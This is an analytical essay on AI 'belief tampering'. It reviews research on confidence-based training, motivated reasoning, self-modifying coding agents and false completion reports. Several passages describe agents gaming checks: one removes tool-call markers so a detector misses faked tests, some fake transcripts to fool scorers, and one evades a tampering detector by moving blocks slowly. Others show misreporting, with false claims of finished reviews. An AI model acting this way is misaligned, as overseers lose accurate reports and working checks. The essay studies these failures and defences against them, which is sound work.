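*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves under simplifying assumptions that rewards for low entropy and for self-certainty both make a model's outputs less varied. Rewarding answers that match the majority vote has a similar effect, because a model's answers match the majority most often when they vary least.

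All three rewards can raise test scores. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with self-certainty as the only reward. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 67.3 to 79.2 per cent. Training on correct answers instead raised it to 82.6 per cent. On programming problems, which the training did not include, self-certainty raised accuracy from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent, while training on correct maths answers lowered it to 8.5 per cent.

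Majority voting did about as well. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in maths. The model's peak accuracy on three sets of competition problems was about double its accuracy before training. They repeated the experiment with three collections of training problems. Peak accuracy matched the accuracy from training on correct answers for two of the collections, and reached about 75 per cent of it for DAPO, a harder collection.

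Some of these gains can occur without any information about confidence. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared rewarding six models for low entropy with rewarding them for putting the answer in the required format. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy over five tests was 50.2 per cent before training, 52.8 with the format reward and 57.7 with the entropy reward. Assigning rewards by the equivalent of a coin toss also gave 52.8. About a third of the improvement with the entropy reward could therefore have come from training of almost any kind.

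The remaining two thirds is harder to dismiss, but Prabhudesai and colleagues mostly trained and tested on the same questions, though without using the answers. Only GSM8K had separate test questions. On those, the entropy reward beat the format reward for three of the six models, and by more than one percentage point only for Mistral-7B, which went from 39.3 to 49.2 per cent. Several of the other models were already above 85 per cent, so they had less room to improve.

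### What happens to right and wrong answers

An invented example shows how a model can score higher just by becoming surer. A model faces 100 questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. On 70 questions it gives the right answer with probability 0.65, and on the other 30 with probability 0.35. If it answers each question once, the expected number of right answers is

(70 × 0.65) + (30 × 0.35) = 45.5 + 10.5 = 56

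Suppose a program chooses between two answers to each of 100 questions. Its more likely answer always has probability 0.65, and is right on 70 questions and wrong on 30. Training then rewards answers that match the majority of seven samples. The less likely answer wins the vote about one time in five, so some updates strengthen it, but on average training strengthens the answer that was already ahead. According to a proof in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), the probability of that answer approaches 1 as training continues, whether or not it is right.

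A reward for confidence can have the same effect. One of the entropy rewards in *No Free Lunch* is the average log probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer. A one-token answer with probability 0.65 gets a reward of −0.43, and one with probability 0.35 gets −1.05, so the more probable answer again gets the higher reward.

This kind of training is called sharpening. It raises the example model's accuracy from 56 to 70 per cent and its confidence from 65 to 100 per cent. The table also shows the effect on a model whose leading answer is right on only 30 of the 100 questions.

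| Probability of the leading answer | Accuracy if it is right on 70 questions | Accuracy if it is right on 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.80 | 62% | 38% |
| 1.00 | 70% | 30% |

When each question has two possible answers, sharpening raises accuracy if the leading answer is right more than half the time and otherwise lowers it, but the reward is the same in both cases.

The model that improved hasn't learned anything new about the questions. A user could have got 70 right answers from the original model by asking it each question many times and taking the most common answer. Shafayat and colleagues made roughly this comparison when they applied majority-vote training directly to test questions. The trained model outperformed a majority vote of the original model's answers, but only by a limited amount.

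Sharpening also makes the model's errors permanent, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only the answers that a model produces. Before training, the example model would get about 10 of the 30 harder questions right on a single attempt, and 32 attempts at any one of them would almost certainly include a right answer. After training, it would get none of the 30 right even with 32 attempts at each, so a perfect checker would have no right answers to reward.

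In the example, calibration gets worse while accuracy improves. The model starts out 65 per cent confident in leading answers that are right 70 per cent of the time, and ends up 100 per cent confident in the same answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite the fact that accuracy and confidence rose together during training as evidence for their method, and conclude that the model is well calibrated overall. But accuracy and confidence also rise together in the example, where training turns slight underconfidence into severe overconfidence. They do warn in their limitations section that a model can be confidently wrong and that calibration errors could make the method fail catastrophically.

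Zhao and colleagues present better evidence that confidence stays informative. After training on self-certainty, their model scored its right answers higher than its wrong ones, and separated them more clearly than a model trained on correct answers did. The scores therefore rank answers well, which is useful for choosing among them, but they could still all be too high.

The training objective has the same form as Caplin and Leahy's model of wishful thinking, in which the coefficient *c* weights the penalty for departing from the evidence. Zhao and colleagues penalize departures from the original model, also measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a coefficient of 0.005. If the majority answers were fixed in advance, the best policy under this objective would multiply the odds of each rewarded answer by exp(1/0.005), or about 10⁸⁷. Real training stops long before that point, but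 a penalty this small would do little to preserve the model's uncertainty.

### Why the gains stop

In the example, accuracy levels off at 70 per cent, but in several experiments it fell. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped toward its maximum. By then the model was writing a string of essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

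Training can reach this state because all the questions share one set of weights. A model that answers "12" to everything always gives matching answers, so it gets the same reward as a model that consistently gives its own best answer to each question. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that giving every question the same answer becomes the easier solution when the questions are hard and new ones keep arriving. When they trained on a test of only 30 questions, the model came to repeat the same answer each time it attempted a given question, for nearly all the questions, but accuracy stayed high, much as with the sharpened model in the example.

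Rewards for confidence can fail in another way. Zhang and colleagues tracked accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, while training several models on self-certainty:

| Model | Before training | 20 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
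| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |

For Qwen2.5-3B, they also separated right answers from correctly formatted ones. Before training, 291 of the model's answers were right, but 31 of those were in the wrong format and earned no credit. After 20 steps 289 were right, and only one of them was badly formatted, so the whole early gain came from formatting. By 40 steps the number of right answers had fallen to 261. (The text of *No Free Lunch* gives 235, but the paper's own breakdown adds up to 261.)

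Sharpening might have added little here because Zhang and colleagues always took the most likely next token in their test instead of sampling. The model in the invented example would score about 70 per cent on such a test both before and after training, since its most likely answers don't change.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence. As training continued, most of their models used fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "check", which often introduce a second look at an earlier step. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of these words fell by more than a third over 80 steps. This can help at first. When asked for the remainder of a long polynomial, the untrained model found the right answer, −13*x* + 3, and confirmed it by substituting two values of *x*, but then kept reconsidering how to present the answer until it ran out of space. After 80 steps of training to reduce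 entropy, the model did the same problem quickly, but it added up 5 + 7 − 12 − 8 − 5 as −5 instead of −13 and stopped without making a substitution that would have exposed the mistake.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation and a few worked examples. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lost accuracy even though it used few such words before training. The decline also depended on the exact reward. With one entropy reward, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 59.1 to 78.8 per cent on MATH500 over 80 steps, but fell from 50.0 to 30.8 per cent on a harder competition.

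Some models gain more from such training than others. Zhang and colleagues mixed the weights of a raw model with those of a version already trained to follow instructions. They found that the mixtures with more varied outputs gained accuracy, while the most confident ones gained little or nothing. This fits the decline of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from the first measurement onwards. But all six models that improved in the experiments by Prabhudesai and colleagues had also been trained to follow instructions, so high initial confidence can't be the whole explanation.

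The maths specialist, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, improved steadily but might have stopped improving with longer training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained a closely related model for longer and found that training with self-certainty as the reward collapsed after about 200 steps, though majority voting remained stable on maths problems. Every other combination of model and subject in that comparison eventually failed under both kinds of reward. On science questions, a general model's majority-vote reward spiked and then its performance fell.

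The damage depends on the kind of collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that rewards for entropy and self-certainty concentrate probability on a very small set of tokens. Majority voting instead taught a model to insert a consistent wrong answer at the end of mostly intact reasoning, and its performance on other tasks hardly changed. Shafayat and colleagues saw a more severe collapse, in which the text before the final answer also became meaningless. As of October 2026, the question of when training without correct answers works "remains unsettled", according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026).

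### Keeping the old model as the judge

The majority answers in these experiments come from the model being trained, so each update also changes the standard used for the next one. This resembles future-belief evaluation. The alternative is to record the original model's majority answers before training and reward agreement with those, which corresponds to current-belief evaluation.

Shafayat and colleagues tried this and found that training became much more stable, with about the same accuracy as before. A model that answers "12" to everything would match few of the recorded answers, so it would receive little reward. However, the example model would still get the same 30 questions wrong, because the recorded answers would include its original mistakes.

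Zhao and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. When they used the original model to score the self-certainty of new answers, the model in training learned to exploit the score after about 100 steps. It added an already solved problem after its answer to the question, which raised the average confidence of the text. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scoring model changed along with the model in training, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that changing the scoring model prevents exploitation.

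The two results are compatible because the frozen judges were used differently. A recorded answer is a fixed target that the model can't influence, whereas a frozen scoring model has to assess text it has never seen, and a model in training can search for text that gets too high a score. The parcel robot exploited the same weakness when it wedged parcels in the mouth of the box because a reward function misinterpreted the robot's belief state. In both cases, freezing the judge's beliefs doesn't help if the judge misinterprets its input.

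Training on a self-certainty score can also fail when the score changes during training. Zhang and colleagues used such a score in a very similar setup, on the same 7,500 problems, and got the declines in the table above. Updating the score may prevent one form of exploitation without preventing overconfidence.

Shafayat and colleagues tested two other remedies. The first was to stop training early. To decide when to stop, they set aside 1 per cent of the DAPO problems with their correct answers, and accuracy on these peaked at nearly the same time as accuracy on the other tests. The second was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented the collapse through three passes over the data. They could find these problems without knowing the answers by choosing those on which the original model's answers agreed most often.

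In the example, training on easier problems would mean removing questions on which the leading answer is likely to be wrong. The model's own votes can identify these questions only if it agrees with itself less when it is wrong. The example model has 0.65 confidence in both its right and wrong leading answers, so its votes couldn't identify the 30 questions to remove. That would require correct answers from an outside source, and stopping early also relies on a few of these.

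### Reasoning toward a trained conclusion

Training can also distort how a model argues for an answer, even if nobody rewards its confidence. Howe and Carroll (2025) studied this in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, using a version of Llama that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one setting, they rewarded the model for recommending gambles over safe options. They then added a list of principles to its instructions, including the instruction to prefer safe options, and asked it to reason through the principles.

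As training progressed, the model followed the principles less and interpreted them more loosely to support the gamble. A second model, trained to recommend safe options and then told to prefer gambles, did the same to support the safe options. Two more models showed the same pattern with immediate and delayed payoffs. A fifth, trained to comply with harmful requests, argued that writing a racist essay would anger people and so raise awareness of racism.

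Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term psychologists use for reasoning toward a desired conclusion. To measure it, they had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate each piece of reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them independently rated 50 examples. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within a point in 46. A small monitoring model flagged some answers when given the answer alone but approved them when it was also given the motivated reasoning.

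The effect appeared in all five settings, but all five used the same small model and about 60 test questions each. In four of them, the instructions asked the model what it thought the right answer was before asking it to work through the principles, which encourages it to justify an answer it has already chosen. With more direct instructions, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly. The ratings also rose almost in step with disobedience, so the rating model may partly have been scoring the disobedience itself.

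This resembles the parcel robot that looks for reasons to doubt only the bad reports. In both cases, the conclusion affects how much weight a consideration gets. But Howe and Carroll rewarded recommendations, not a belief that some goal had been met. Their results also concern written reasoning, which may differ from how the model reached its answer.

### Training pressure and the choice to edit

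None of these experiments gave a model the choice of editing its own beliefs. The training program calculated which changes to the weights would raise the reward and applied them. The model didn't forecast what it would believe afterwards or compare that with its current beliefs, so the results can't show whether a planner using current-belief evaluation would refuse such an edit. This training is closer to the unconscious process in Brunnermeier and Parker's model.

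Training on confidence can count as belief tampering even though the researchers wanted accuracy and used confidence as a stand-in, because the training program ranked changes only by the confidence they produced. Calibration rewards differ because they depend on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

These probabilities are less clearly beliefs about success. A token's probability measures how likely the model is to write it next, and after a page of working that leads to 72, "72" will be very likely even if the working is wrong. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence in the final answer's tokens was a poor guide to whether the answer was right, and that average confidence over the last part of the response was a better one. Training could therefore make a model much surer of its wording without changing any estimate it has of its chance of being right.

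An experimenter could test for a deliberate edit by giving a model a file containing the trust parameter for one of its tools and explaining that its later decisions will use whatever value is there. The model would be rewarded in one condition for completing the task, and in the other for its recorded confidence that it had completed it. Coding agents that rewrite their own programs already have similar access to their own settings. If the model raised the value, the experimenter would also need to find out whether it then skipped checks it would otherwise have made, since the higher number could be just another inflated grade.

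## What has been observed in systems that change themselves

Some coding agents already rewrite their own programs, and many more keep notes that guide their later work. A typical agent is a language model with ordinary software around it that supplies instructions, tools and a memory. When such a system misjudges its own success, the fault may lie in the check that scores it, the record it stores for later, the report it gives a user, or its own estimate of its progress. Only a change to that estimate can be belief tampering in the strict sense.

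### A perfect score with the fault still there

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. The proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires are impractical for real software, so the Darwin version tests each change instead. It keeps an archive of agents that begins with one. In each round, a program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The underlying language model never changes.

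After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the original. Scores come from an external test, so an agent's confidence in itself doesn't improve its chance of being selected. The agents also can't edit the procedure that picks parents and maintains the archive. Two less restricted systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

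Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one log, its output included a fabricated run of six passing tests, followed by a claim that the problem had been fixed and verified.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's software added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2, with one point for avoiding imitations and one for actually using tools. After 150 rounds, one agent had reached 1.67 by partly repairing the fault. Another scored 2 after only two modifications, one of which removed the markers from the log. The model could still invent tool results, but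 the detector could no longer identify them.

The agent had instructions to leave the markers alone, and Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from it. They report that agents cheated in this way more often when they could see that code. Still, the edit looks like a tidier format for the log. Zhang and colleagues don't establish whether the agent foresaw the effect on its score, and the selection process would have favoured the edit either way.

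This case is similar to the parcel robot taping a leaf across its sensor's beam. The edit interfered with the success check, but there is no evidence that the agent became more confident that it had fixed the fault. The original fault is closer to a false belief, because once the invented test results are part of the model's input, it continues as though they were real, like the model that guessed "Maxwell" and then defended the guess.

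### Memories that make later judgement worse

An agent can also change its behaviour by writing notes to itself. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent that spent three rounds on programming tasks and drew strategies from them. Once these strategies were in its instructions, the share of harmful coding requests it refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

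In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 sets of memories about past actions in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and the ratings those actions had earned. They gave seven leading models these memories and a new request. On average, the models made an unsafe choice in 71.8 per cent of cases, typically repeating what had earned good ratings instead of doing what the situation called for. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the memories, none of the models made an unsafe choice. Telling the models to treat memories as references, not rules, lowered the average to 51.4 per cent.

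Because the researchers wrote these memories, the experiment shows how models respond to a misleading record but not how an agent acquires one. A simulation of 100 customer-service conversations addresses the latter. The agent behaved steadily until round 60, when its unsafe answers suddenly increased. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. That conclusion may well be true. The agent's mistake was to pursue ratings at the shop's expense, which doesn't require a false belief about customer satisfaction.

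When models changed their own weights by training on tasks they had generated, their safety declined gradually. Shao and colleagues found that one agent stopped avoiding phishing websites after training itself. Extra safety training raised another model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

A faulty lesson may also survive its own deletion. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent follows a bad rule, stores a log of what it did, and later derives the same rule from that log. This is much like the parcel robot reading its own log entry as if it came from a second sensor. They compared four kinds of memory, using three models on three sets of tasks:

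| What the agent kept | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Logs only, with temporary guidance written for each task | 59.9% |
| Logs only | 53.5% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Logs and lessons | 49.3% |

The best design also learned when to write guidance and when to use the logs directly, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of keeping lessons. In a narrower comparison that did isolate this effect, discarding the lessons improved success in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. The evidence that errors are passed on through the logs is weaker, because it consists of associations between older and newer lessons.

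*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise finds that self-written lessons accumulate errors, especially if the agent keeps a lesson because it helped on the task that produced it. This is a poor way to select lessons, but it ranks them by performance, not by how confident they make the agent. Other causes may also contribute. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) attributes part of the decline in web-browsing agents to underspecified tasks and leaves the rest unexplained.

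### Reports of work that nobody did

Most of the agents in studies of false reports don't rewrite themselves. Their reports are still relevant because an agent that resumes a task often starts from an earlier agent's account of it, so a false report to a user can also mislead the next agent about what was done.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit in each model's input. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, meaning that no line unique to that file had reached it. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the planted defects, compared with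 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file.

Each agent's input recorded which files it had opened, so the agent had the information it needed to report correctly, but it may not have used it. An agent could lose track during a long review, or trust the summary of a subagent, a second agent it had given part of the work. Requiring Claude models to use subagents increased the number of complete reviews but also made the remaining incomplete ones more likely to mislead.

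Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion. They did not test this, but they cite OpenAI's explanation that an earlier model, o3, made false claims because its graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Such training acts directly on what the model reports. It might produce a model that reports completion despite correctly estimating that it hasn't finished, or one that writes "complete" without forming any estimate.

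False claims are also common in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 per cent of the reports. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69.3 per cent overstated success.

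Some of these look like honest mistakes. One agent reported that its change would create the missing tables in a database, but the routine it used discarded every command because each block began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user reported the same errors again. In a more suggestive case, an agent ran a code checker, kept only the output lines containing "Checked", and reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. The filter worked like a sensor that can't register failure, but programmers also filter output to keep it short, and the session doesn't show why this agent did.

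Smyth and colleagues recount an incident with stronger evidence of deliberate falsification, from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a hacking test expected the scoring program to inspect their transcripts and experimented with ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. An agent that fakes a record to influence a scorer presumably knows the record is false, so this looks like lying to a success check.

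### Whether any case is belief tampering

| Case | What changed | What it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Removed markers, faked tool calls | The success check or its input | The scoring program |
| Refund rule, reused lessons | The stored record | The agent's later decisions |
| Claims of complete reviews | The report to a user | The user, or a later agent |
| Invented test results | Possibly the agent's own estimate | The agent itself |

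None of these cases meets the strict test for belief tampering, and there seems to be no documented case that does. The test requires evidence that the agent's estimate of its success changed, and that some process chose the change because it raised that estimate. The invented test results may satisfy the first condition, but there is no evidence that they satisfy the second. A stored lesson can also alter later estimates, but these memory systems selected lessons for task results or ratings, and the experiments didn't measure whether the lessons made agents more confident of success. The experiments that trained models on their own confidence come closer to satisfying the second condition, but the researchers chose that reward.

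### Telling a false belief from a known falsehood

Even the first condition is hard to establish, because an agent can confidently report something it doesn't believe. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found agents in simulated physical environments that reported success after making no progress. They might have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task, and it was impossible to tell which from their behaviour.

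*Telling FIBS* (2026) defines a "knowing falsehood" as a statement the model believes to be false. Applying this definition requires evidence of the model's belief besides the statement. *"Did you lie?"* (2026) divides this evidence into what a model says and does, what its internal states show, and what experimenters have trained it to believe. It doesn't claim that any of these is enough alone, since different beliefs can lead to the same behaviour.

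An agent's later actions are the most direct test of whether it believes its own report. If the parcel robot reports a delivery but accepts a free second delivery, it probably doubts its report. If it declines, it may be certain of success or indifferent to the parcel. Language models also don't always act on what they know. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared agents' beliefs and actions in small grid worlds, and concluded that some failures came from how the agents turned information into action rather than from a lack of information. An action that conflicts with a report is therefore only weak evidence that the agent disbelieved it.

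A bet can measure how confident the robot is. The operator could offer it a ticket that costs 0.8 and pays 1 if somebody opens the box and finds the parcel. The ticket is worth buying only at a credence above 0.8. In a small pilot with fictional coins, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) found that models were correct about 99 per cent of the time when they placed the largest bets and much less often when they placed tiny ones, so the size of a bet carried real information about confidence. But a model trained to appear successful might also bet heavily, for the same reason that it might give itself a high grade. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) looks for mismatches between bets and beliefs by comparing each bet with the confidence in the model's private notes, which helps only if the model is candid in them.

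The third source of evidence is a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell honest cases from deceptive ones using a model's internal activity. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe that ranked falsified runs above others with a score of 0.979, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It detected 56.8 per cent of the falsified runs when its threshold was set to raise false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when the threshold was set for 1 per cent. The probe used the activity of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts from Gemini, so it can show that a transcript looks falsified, but not what Gemini believed when writing it.

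Probes are worse at detecting lies when the model wasn't instructed to lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00 when the model had been instructed to deceive, but between 0.53 and 0.72 when the deception was spontaneous. The lower figures are more relevant to false completion reports, which usually arise without such an instruction. One reason for the difference may be that a probe can learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found in a game where models sometimes lied. *Telling FIBS*, however, reports that probes can detect deception that a model doesn't put into words.

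A perfect lie detector would still miss belief tampering. As its title indicates, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) finds that probes miss a model that sincerely holds a harmful view. A robot that has overwritten its credence with 0.99 isn't lying when it reports a delivery. If each test worked perfectly, and every robot wanted to win its bets, the results for a jammed parcel would be:

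| Robot that reports a delivery | Accepts a free second delivery | Buys the ticket at 0.8 | Probe detects a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly mistaken | No | Yes | No |
| Has tampered with its credence | No | Yes | No |
| Knows it failed and wants to deliver | Yes | No | Yes |
| Knows it failed and doesn't care | No | No | Yes |

The tests separate robots that believe their reports from robots that don't, but they give identical results for the mistaken robot and the tampering one. To tell these two apart, an investigator needs to know how confident the robot was before the edit, what evidence arrived, and whether the robot would have made the edit on the same grounds if it had lowered its confidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive preserves the code changes behind each agent, so an investigator could trace an edit there, but would still have to find where the agent stores its estimate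 of success, if it has one.

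## Design rules that follow, and what they cost

A designer who decides in advance which edits a robot may make can make it easier for investigators to work out why the robot raised its own confidence. The rule still has to allow genuine corrections.

### Telling recalibration from tampering

Suppose the robot may edit its beliefs only if, judged by the beliefs it holds now, the edit will make its credences more accurate about outcomes that it did not select. It must also be disposed to make the same edit on the same grounds if the conclusion had gone the other way. Each part of this criterion blocks a different shortcut:

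- Because the robot uses its present beliefs, an edit can't supply the evidence for itself.
- Because the edit must improve accuracy, a belief can't qualify by being comforting or useful.
- Because the robot doesn't select the outcomes, it can't test itself only on easy parcels.
- Because the direction of the conclusion mustn't matter, it can't look for faults only after bad news.

A broken sensor shows why the last part is needed. A robot starts with a credence of 0.5 that it has made its delivery, and its sensor is right 60 per cent of the time. When the sensor reports "not delivered", the robot's credence falls to 0.4. The robot then finds a crack that makes the sensor's reports random, so it lowers its estimate of the sensor's accuracy to 50 per cent, and its credence rises back to 0.5. This edit is correct, although it also makes success seem more likely. It passes if the robot would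 also have inspected the sensor after a report of "delivered", when finding the crack would have lowered its credence from 0.6 to 0.5.

If the robot inspects its sensor only after bad news, it fails the test even though every crack it finds is real. Suppose half of all sensors are cracked. After "not delivered", its credence that the parcel arrived is 0.5 if the sensor is cracked and 0.4 if it is sound, which averages 0.45. After "delivered", it never inspects the sensor and keeps a credence of 0.6 when 0.55 would be right. Its average credence is 0.525, although only half the parcels arrive. A fixed inspection schedule would remove the bias.

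The criterion is awkward for self-fulfilling beliefs. If a customer holds the box open only for a confident robot, the robot raises its credence from 0.1 to 0.9 so that more parcels will arrive. This edit doesn't qualify as recalibration, because the robot wouldn't make the opposite edit and has helped select the outcome.

It is better to treat the edit as an action, like a second delivery, than to ban it for that reason. The robot should be allowed to make the edit if its present beliefs predict a better result and the new credence will be accurate once it is in place.

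The criterion concerns why an agent made an edit, which nobody can tell from the changed number. A designer therefore needs ways to make bad reasons less likely or to catch their effects.

### Judging edits by present beliefs

The most direct method is to build a planner that uses current-belief evaluation. The support for this method is theoretical and comes from Theorem 16, extended from goals to beliefs, and from Claims 8 and 9 on agents with belief-based rewards. The main drawback is that the agent may resist attempts to fix its mistakes, as the parcel robot did when it refused an engineer's correction to its trust parameter.

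The engineer may do better to give the robot evidence than a new setting. Suppose the robot has a prior of 0.3 that it has made the delivery. It is 90 per cent sure that its sensor is a good one, which is right 95 per cent of the time, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is a poor one, which is right only 60 per cent of the time. The engineer runs a test that identifies the sensor's type correctly nine times in ten, and the result is "poor". The robot's odds in favour of the good sensor fall from 9 to 1 to even. Its credence after a "delivered" report falls to 0.60, which is still high enough to drive on when a second delivery is worth 0.48. If another independent test agrees, the credence falls to 0.43 and the robot goes back.

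Given its current beliefs, the robot expects a free test either to help or to make no difference, so it has no reason to resist one. But it must have assigned some probability from the start to the sensor being poor.

Everitt and colleagues describe the same approach for goals, where the agent treats what people tell it as evidence about the reward function they intend. They warn that an agent with a wrong model of its users may judge a genuine correction uninformative and ignore it, and that an agent that values information may seek it by unwelcome means, such as forcefully interrogating someone. The designer also has to specify how people's feedback relates to what they want, since the agent never observes the intended rewards and so can't learn that relationship from its data.

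An alternative in the same paper is to have the agent pursue the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. Nothing the agent actually does can then change its target. The parcel robot, for example, would use the trust parameter its engineers would have chosen if it had kept to a fixed inspection schedule. But the agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made in the hypothetical case.

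Everitt and colleagues suggest combining learning from evidence with indifference to changes in the learning process itself. The agent plans for what it may learn but ignores the possibility that people might replace its learning procedure. If that procedure goes wrong, users can switch it off and set the reward function by hand. Applied to beliefs, this would let the engineer show the robot the test results or, if it can't take them in, write in the value directly. But a robot indifferent to such changes won't defend its beliefs against a bad edit by somebody else.

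### Keeping the judge out of the agent's reach

If someone else judges how well a robot has done, the robot gains nothing directly by writing 0.99 into its own memory. But the robot and the judge are usually in the same environment, so the robot may be able to interfere with the judge or with the message the judge sends.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated 3D environment for studying this. Most simulations send the agent its reward through a channel it can't touch, but in REALab all feedback passes through physical objects, mainly pairs of blocks whose distance apart along one axis encodes a number. The agent can push or carry the blocks. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading as well. Experimenters can compare the number written to the blocks with the number the agent reads.

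*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this environment to test a training method. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. The supervisor rates the second action, taking long-term consequences into account, and the training program uses the rating to adjust only that action's probability.

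For example, suppose a robot spends half its time delivering parcels and half shaking the blocks. The supervisor rates delivering 1 and shaking 0, but shaking adds 10 to whatever rating the robot reads. Under ordinary training, the robot reads 1 for delivering and 10 for shaking. With separate draws, the robot is shaking the blocks half the time whichever action it asks about, which adds 5 to both ratings on average. It therefore reads an average of 6 for delivering and 5 for shaking, so delivering still rates 1 higher. Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected training update is the same as it would be without corruption if the corruption adds the same amount whatever the agent asked.

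In the main experiment, the agent could collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the number read ever differed by more than 10 from the number written.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
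| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward through a channel the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its figure of about 6 per cent probably reflects accidental knocks. Approval alone produced much of the improvement. An agent that maximises only the rating of its present action won't cross the room to reach the blocks, though it did pick them up when it passed them. Decoupling removed most or all of what remained.

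The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the results don't show how well the method would work with an ordinary human judge. Each figure also averages only two training runs.

The detector's failure matters to anyone who plans to catch and punish tampering. It caught all tampering by a previously unseen agent. But when the experimenters trained an agent against it, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

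Decoupled approval is vulnerable to what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the rating only when the question is about that same action. If shaking the blocks added 10 only to answers about shaking, those answers would average 5 while answers about delivering stayed at 1, and training would favour shaking. Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings, though they suspect the method may still work if such actions are rare enough.

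REALab's blocks store feedback rather than beliefs, but the method suggests a way to review edits to beliefs. The robot could ask an engineer about a proposed edit without making it first, so the edit couldn't affect the evidence she sees.

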